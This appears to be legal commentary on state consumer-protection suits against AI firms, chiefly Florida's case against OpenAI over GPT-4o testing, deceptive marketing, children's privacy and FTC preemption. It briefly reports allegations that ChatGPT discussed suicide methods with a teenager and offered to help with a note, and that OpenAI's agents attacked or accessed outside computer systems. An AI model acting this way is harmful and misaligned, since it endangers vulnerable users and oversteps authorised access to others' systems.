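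Another problem is that a chatbot's use of "I" may not deceive anyone. Most adults know that ChatGPT is software. Florida concedes that some users know this, but says they may still believe the software is aware. The claim is stronger for children, since deception law generally looks at an advertisement from the viewpoint of the people it targets.

### Release without adequate testing

Florida's main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch to beat a Google announcement by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. One employee said the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe." A member of the team that assesses catastrophic risks conceded that the process had been "squeezed."

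The state uses these facts to argue that offering a product without adequate testing is an unfair practice, and that telling the public that testing was adequate while "actively undermining safety in the pursuit of profit" is a deceptive one. The deception claim requires a statement about testing that consumers saw, and the complaint cites few. The unfairness claim doesn't require such a statement, but a judge has to decide how much testing is enough for a chatbot, and there was no agreed standard in 2024.

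This allegation is linked to the others because, according to Florida, Brooks and several people who died or killed others used GPT-4o. But the preparedness team, whose testing OpenAI cut short, looks for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons. An extra month of that work might not have revealed what ChatGPT does in a long conversation with a suicidal teenager.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the harm

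Florida's complaint describes suicides, murders and a mass shooting in detail. Adam Raine, 16, died after ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help with a note, according to his family's lawsuit. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how his gun worked minutes before the shooting began. OpenAI will probably argue that these people made their own decisions, that some were already ill or violent, and that much of the information was available elsewhere.

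That argument matters less in a UDAP case than in a private one. To prove deception, the state doesn't have to connect a misleading statement to a death. Causation does matter under the three-part unfairness test, and it is essential to the negligence counts. Florida's deception claim, its simplest, therefore depends least on the most harrowing part of the complaint.

Studies could show harm across many users, but the ones Florida relies on are weaker than it suggests:

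- In a medical trial, people using AI misdiagnosed conditions about as often as people working without it. This undercuts advertising that presents ChatGPT as a health adviser. It does not show that ChatGPT left anyone worse off.
- An MIT study found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the use.
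- In a Florida Atlantic University survey, 13 percent of teenage chatbot users had been exposed to suicidal messages. The survey asked about chatbots in general, and some companion apps are much less restricted than ChatGPT.

### Free speech and Section 230

A chatbot maker can also argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. The amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so the claims about OpenAI's own marketing are fairly safe from this argument. Claims about the conversations themselves are more at risk, because an order about what a chatbot may discuss, or whether it may write "I," regulates words.

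The best-known ruling on chatbot safety comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a private suit brought by a mother after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech, and let the mother's claim under Florida's UDAP statute proceed. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision. It does not bind the state judges now hearing the OpenAI cases.

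Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields online services from liability for content that others provide, so a forum is generally not liable for its users' posts. Its protection does not extend to content that a company helped to create, which makes it a weak defense for chatbots such as ChatGPT that compose their own answers. OpenAI would have a better case where ChatGPT only passed on text from a website. Allegations about OpenAI's advertisements and testing don't depend on third-party content. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss *Garcia*.

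### Florida's request to stop new models

On September 28, 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wants the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, forbid misstatements about its safety and accuracy, and restrict its first-person language and its efforts to prolong conversations. The motion cites as evidence incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or gained access to outside computer systems.

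In the motion, Florida's lawyers call the request unusual because OpenAI had supposedly endorsed it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. This is clever but not much of a legal argument. OpenAI says rules should cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company," and a firm can favor a general slowdown without agreeing to stop while its competitors continue.

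The request about new models is the hardest to fit within the UDAP statute. Florida's law covers "trade or commerce," which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. Training a model that nobody can use yet is none of these, and OpenAI's offices are in California. The agent incidents show why a state might worry about unreleased systems, but the owners of the computers were not necessarily ChatGPT customers, and a break-in does not mislead a consumer. Florida may do better to base this request on its claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance.

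Texas has made a narrower request, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). It wants to prohibit the release of any new model to Texas users until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed the model's guardrails and approved its release. Attorneys general requested a similar outside review in December 2025, but this one would be binding on OpenAI. The Texas request is also easier to reconcile with a consumer protection statute because it concerns distribution within Texas. A judge would still have to decide what the evaluator should test for, which neither state's UDAP statute specifies.

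No ruling on Florida's motion has been reported. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists it as under deliberation.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, nine months after Kentucky sued. A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Kentucky can therefore probably continue to seek an injunction and a judgment that sets a penalty. It would have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy case, where it would compete with other creditors.

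States also have some grounds to object if a bankrupt company tries to sell its users' personal data, because bankruptcy law limits sales that would break the company's own privacy policy. Users had told Character.AI's characters things they might have told nobody else, and a buyer could want those conversations.

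## How state powers compare with those of the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the model for the state statutes, and could bring many of the claims that states have brought against OpenAI. It can act nationwide, but it usually can't collect money for a company's first violation. The Trump administration has also asked the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state AI laws, so the states now have to defend some of their laws against the FTC.

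### Powers and remedies

| | FTC under Section 5 | Attorney general under a UDAP statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | The FTC | The attorney general |
| Private suits | None | Allowed, with limits that vary by state |
| Money for a first violation | Usually no penalty; refunds only by a slow route | Usually penalties and restitution |
| Rulemaking | National rules, which can take years | Some attorneys general can write rules |
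| Geographic reach | The whole country | Conduct that affects the state |
| Resources | Roughly 1,200 staff, who also handle antitrust | Often a small office, but states can share lawyers |

Until 2021 the FTC could get refunds quickly by going straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the agency ask for a permanent injunction, and judges often ordered repayment as well. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case in which a trial court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion over misleading loan terms. The justices held that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not repayment, partly because Congress had provided for refunds under certain conditions elsewhere in the Act.

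Under those conditions, the FTC must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceeding, which the company can appeal. It must then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can skip the administrative stage if the company broke an FTC rule. Penalties, which could reach $53,088 per violation in 2025, also apply mostly to companies that break an existing order or knowingly violate a rule.

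Suppose a company advertised a false accuracy rate and sold 100,000 chatbot subscriptions at $240 a year, 5,000 of them to Florida residents. If the FTC sues under Section 13(b), it can stop the advertising but can't recover any of the $24 million unless the company agrees to pay. Florida could seek $1.2 million for those residents, plus up to $50 million in penalties if a court counted each Florida sale as a willful violation.

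### The FTC's AI cases

TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a March letter from the technology think tank to the FTC, counted 13 consumer protection cases involving AI on the agency's website. None appeared to have led to a decision on the merits. The state AI settlements and lawsuits described so far have not led to one either.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado is the closest federal match to the Pieces settlement. According to Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases*, the FTC alleged that Workado claimed its tool for detecting AI-written text was over 98 percent accurate across all types of text, while testing showed about 53 percent accuracy on non-academic text. An FTC official compared that to a coin toss. Texas never published a measured error rate for Pieces, so outsiders can understand the FTC's case much better.

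The remedies were similar. Workado agreed to limits on its future claims and had to notify customers, but it did not have to pay anything. The FTC made the order final in August 2025 and can now seek penalties if Workado violates it.

The FTC's case against Rytr shows how quickly federal policy can change. Rytr offered an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the reviews contained details the user had never supplied, and that Rytr was giving its subscribers the means to deceive people. The law firm Kelley Drye objected in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position* that the complaint did not allege that anyone had used a generated review to deceive consumers. The FTC barred Rytr from selling the review service. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not described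 a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

The FTC's reversal does not bind the states. Under Oregon's guidance, for example, AI-generated reviews may violate the state's own statute. A company that relied on the FTC's new position could still face a state lawsuit over the same product.

The FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, a few weeks after 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits, use information from conversations and make money from engagement. Companies must answer these orders, but they could ignore the attorneys general's letter. The FTC issued the orders under a power meant for studying an industry, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

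### Would state claims succeed under FTC standards?

Critics argue that state UDAP statutes reach well beyond the federal law they copied. Henry Butler and Joshua Wright tested this in *Are State Consumer Protection Acts Really Little-FTC Acts?* (2011). They gave a sample of litigated state consumer protection claims to a "Shadow Federal Trade Commission" of consumer protection experts, who judged whether the alleged conduct would violate FTC standards and whether the FTC would be likely to act on it.

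The panel found that only about 22 percent of the claims described conduct that would be illegal under FTC standards, and thought most of that conduct would not warrant FTC enforcement. Butler and Wright concluded that private litigation under the state statutes serves a different purpose from the FTC's.

This is useful evidence about private suits but much weaker evidence about the lawsuits against OpenAI. Consumers and their lawyers choose cases for different reasons than an attorney general does. The study sampled litigated claims, so it missed disputes that settled early, including most of an attorney general's assurances. The second finding partly reflects priorities, because a national agency would reasonably ignore a dispute over one car repair even if the mechanic had lied. The sample also predates any enforcement against generative AI.

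The result also depends on the type of claim. Florida's test for deception is nearly the same as the FTC's, so the state's claims about OpenAI's advertising would probably do about as well under Section 5. The state's unfairness claims are more likely to fit the pattern Butler and Wright found, especially if the court uses Florida's older test and doesn't weigh ChatGPT's benefits.

### Florida's children's privacy claim

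Florida's fourth count against OpenAI relies on a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA generally requires operators of online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. It applies to services directed to children, and to other services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data.

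The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT begins collecting data as soon as someone starts a conversation, even before they have an account or have seen the terms of service. The state also alleges that OpenAI actually knows children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it makes this claim "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they don't yet have direct proof. This may be the hardest part of the count to prove, because OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over.

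State attorneys general can sue in federal court under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Florida instead relied on the provision of its unfair and deceptive practices statute that incorporates other consumer laws, and it expressly stated that it was not bringing a claim under COPPA itself.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway. It argued that the reference to COPPA raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On July 10, 2026, Florida asked Judge Cannon to send the case back. The state argued that it was suing only under Florida law and that COPPA was just one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims. It also asked for its legal costs, arguing that OpenAI had no objectively reasonable basis for the move.

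A company can usually move a case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. A plaintiff who pleads only state law can normally stay in state court, but a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida quoted two exceptions in *Gillespie v. Google LLC*. The case can be federal if the state claims raise substantial questions of federal law, or if federal law "completely preempts" them.

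Courts apply a four-part test to the first exception. A New York federal court wrote in a *Memorandum Order and Opinion* (2025) that the federal issue must be necessarily raised, actually disputed, and substantial, and that a federal court must be able to resolve it without disrupting the balance between federal and state courts.

Judge Cannon sent Florida's case back to state court in September. Mealey's reported that she found that there was no federal jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law and that complete preemption did not apply.

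OpenAI had a decent argument on the first two parts of the test. Florida can't win on its COPPA theory unless a court decides whether OpenAI broke COPPA, and the company will surely dispute that. The other two parts favor Florida. The question of what OpenAI knew about its youngest users mainly concerns one company's conduct, so the answer would matter less to federal law as a whole. Many state statutes also borrow federal standards, and treating every such claim as federal would take many consumer cases away from state judges.

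The ruling decided which court will hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA preempts the claim, because ordinary preemption is a defense to a state claim, unlike complete preemption, which makes the claim federal from the start. COPPA bars inconsistent state liability, but a federal appeals court held in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that it did not preempt the state-law claims in that case. That decision isn't binding in Florida, though it will help the state. The Florida court must also decide whether OpenAI violated COPPA.

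Less than three weeks after the remand, Florida asked a state judge for its temporary injunction. Other states can now plead federal privacy violations in the same way with more confidence that their cases will stay in state court, although judges elsewhere don't have to follow Cannon's ruling.

### Executive Order 14365 and the FTC's proposal

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, gave the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models." The order also called for a legislative recommendation for a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

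The FTC released a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. The FTC (2026) said that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance "the state's ideological objectives." The act required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced it, but according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC has similar concerns about the new law because it could make AI companies liable for customers' discriminatory use of their products.

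The FTC argues that AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's goals. A company worried about discrimination liability may change its model's answers, for instance when the model ranks job applicants. In the FTC's view, a company that hides such a change deceives users and violates Section 5, so a state law requiring that deception conflicts with Section 5 and is preempted.

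The last step is the weakest, because a law that requires a company to change its outputs doesn't require it to hide the change, and the FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability through clear disclosure. The disclosure would have to be prominent. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) warned clients that putting it in the terms of service, or showing it once in fine print, would not be enough. Arnold & Porter suggested the FTC might reply that some changes may be too difficult to disclose fully, so a state law could still obstruct Section 5's purpose without requiring anyone to lie.

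The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August. There is no sign that the agency has adopted it since.

### Objections to the preemption theory

EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group, wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. EPIC argued in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that only Congress can preempt state AI laws in this way, and that Congress has repeatedly declined to. It also accused the FTC of discouraging companies from obeying valid state laws by threatening to sue those that comply. Most of the enacted laws EPIC discussed require companies to disclose something to consumers, which is hard to describe as forced deception.

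Before the proposal came out, TechFreedom noted that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law," and cited a Texas federal court's view that state bans on deceptive practices are valid unless they can't coexist with the federal law. The FTC's earlier policy statements on deception and unfairness summarized decided cases, but TechFreedom had found no such decisions on AI. It also reminded FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson that in 2024 he had criticized agencies for announcing de facto rules through supposedly nonbinding statements. The FTC took one piece of TechFreedom's advice and asked for public comment.

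The International Center for Law and Economics, or ICLE, is perhaps the most telling critic because it agrees with the administration that a uniform federal policy may be better than a patchwork of state rules. It still thinks the FTC's legal theory fails, for three reasons:

- Federal law can occupy a whole field and leave no room for the states. The FTC relied on a Supreme Court case about natural gas, where Congress had created a comprehensive federal scheme. ICLE knows of no similar ruling on consumer protection, which states have long regulated alongside the FTC.
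- A state law also gives way if a company can't obey both it and federal law. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.
- A state law can obstruct what Congress wanted to achieve. ICLE thinks this is especially hard to show for a statute as broad as the FTC Act, which has coexisted with state consumer laws for decades.

ICLE's arguments are stronger than EPIC's on the legal question, since EPIC partly assumes that the FTC is trying to preempt state law through a policy statement alone. The FTC can reply that Section 5 preempts state law and that the statement only interprets Section 5. But the agency would still have to show an actual conflict, and ICLE is right that it hasn't identified one.

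### General bans on deception

Even if the FTC's theory is right, it would have little effect on an ordinary deception case. Colorado's law may lead a company to change what its model produces, whereas a general ban on deception only stops the company from misdescribing the model, as Section 5 already does. Pieces could comply with both Texas and the FTC by advertising an error rate it could support.

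Some UDAP remedies more closely resemble the laws that concern the FTC. Florida wants to restrict ChatGPT's first-person language, which would directly change its outputs. Massachusetts barred Earnest from using college default rates to score applicants, even though the rates may help predict who will repay a loan. OpenAI or a lender might argue that such an order makes its system less accurate or less useful. But either company could still tell users about the change, so it would have trouble showing that Section 5 forbids compliance.

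The FTC's proposed statement may affect these cases more through state law than through preemption. Under Florida's UDAP statute, courts must give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5, and some other states have similar provisions. OpenAI could cite the FTC's view that hallucinations caused by technical limits are not deceptive in themselves. A judge might give the statement little weight while it is only a proposal, but it would be harder to dismiss if it becomes final.

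Florida could also use the statement, in which the FTC treats taglines such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as part of an implied promise that AI systems will serve users faithfully. Florida relies on Sam Altman's very similar line about having a team of experts in your pocket, and OpenAI's puffery defense is weaker if the FTC is right about such slogans. Sayyed (2026), in a comment that TechFreedom published, objected that the slogans are puffery and that the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understood an implied claim unless the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself.

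ICLE's free speech argument, by contrast, would help OpenAI against both the FTC and the states. ICLE contends that chatbot answers are protected expression and that an unfairness claim based on misleading answers treats speech itself as the injury. It accepts, however, that the government can pursue false advertising.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by passing a law, but by the end of July 2026 it had not preempted state AI legislation. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium made an exception for generally applicable laws that treat AI like other systems with comparable functions. Most UDAP claims would probably have qualified, though a company might have challenged one that demanded special testing for chatbots. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A later version considered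 in the Senate, which also failed, had listed laws on unfair or deceptive practices among its exceptions.

The White House similarly recommended in March 2026 that Congress override burdensome state AI laws but let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws. Because the main federal proposals have targeted AI-specific laws, attorneys general would probably keep most of their power to sue over false advertising.

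### One national standard or many enforcers

The case for a national standard is strongest where states try to control how a model is designed. OpenAI can't easily train a different model for every state, so the strictest injunction could become the rule for the whole country. A judge in Iowa might order more testing while a judge in Idaho finds the existing testing adequate. Small developers would find it harder than OpenAI to follow 50 sets of demands. A federal agency could set one standard and weigh national costs and benefits, which an attorney general elected in one state has less reason to consider.

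Supporters of state enforcement can point to the FTC's record. The agency can rarely get penalties for a first violation, has brought few AI cases, and abandoned its order against Rytr after a change in leadership. TechFreedom noted in March that the FTC had only two commissioners, both from the same party, although Congress designed it to have five. If the FTC were the only enforcer, two people could end consumer protection enforcement against an AI company nationwide. States can also respond to complaints too local to interest a federal agency, and they can try different remedies before Congress chooses one.

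Uniformity is a weak reason to stop states from enforcing ordinary bans on deception, because a company that describes its product truthfully can use the same advertisement in every state. A national rule from Congress would be most useful for the testing and design of chatbots, where state judges currently have little to guide them beyond a general ban on unfair practices.
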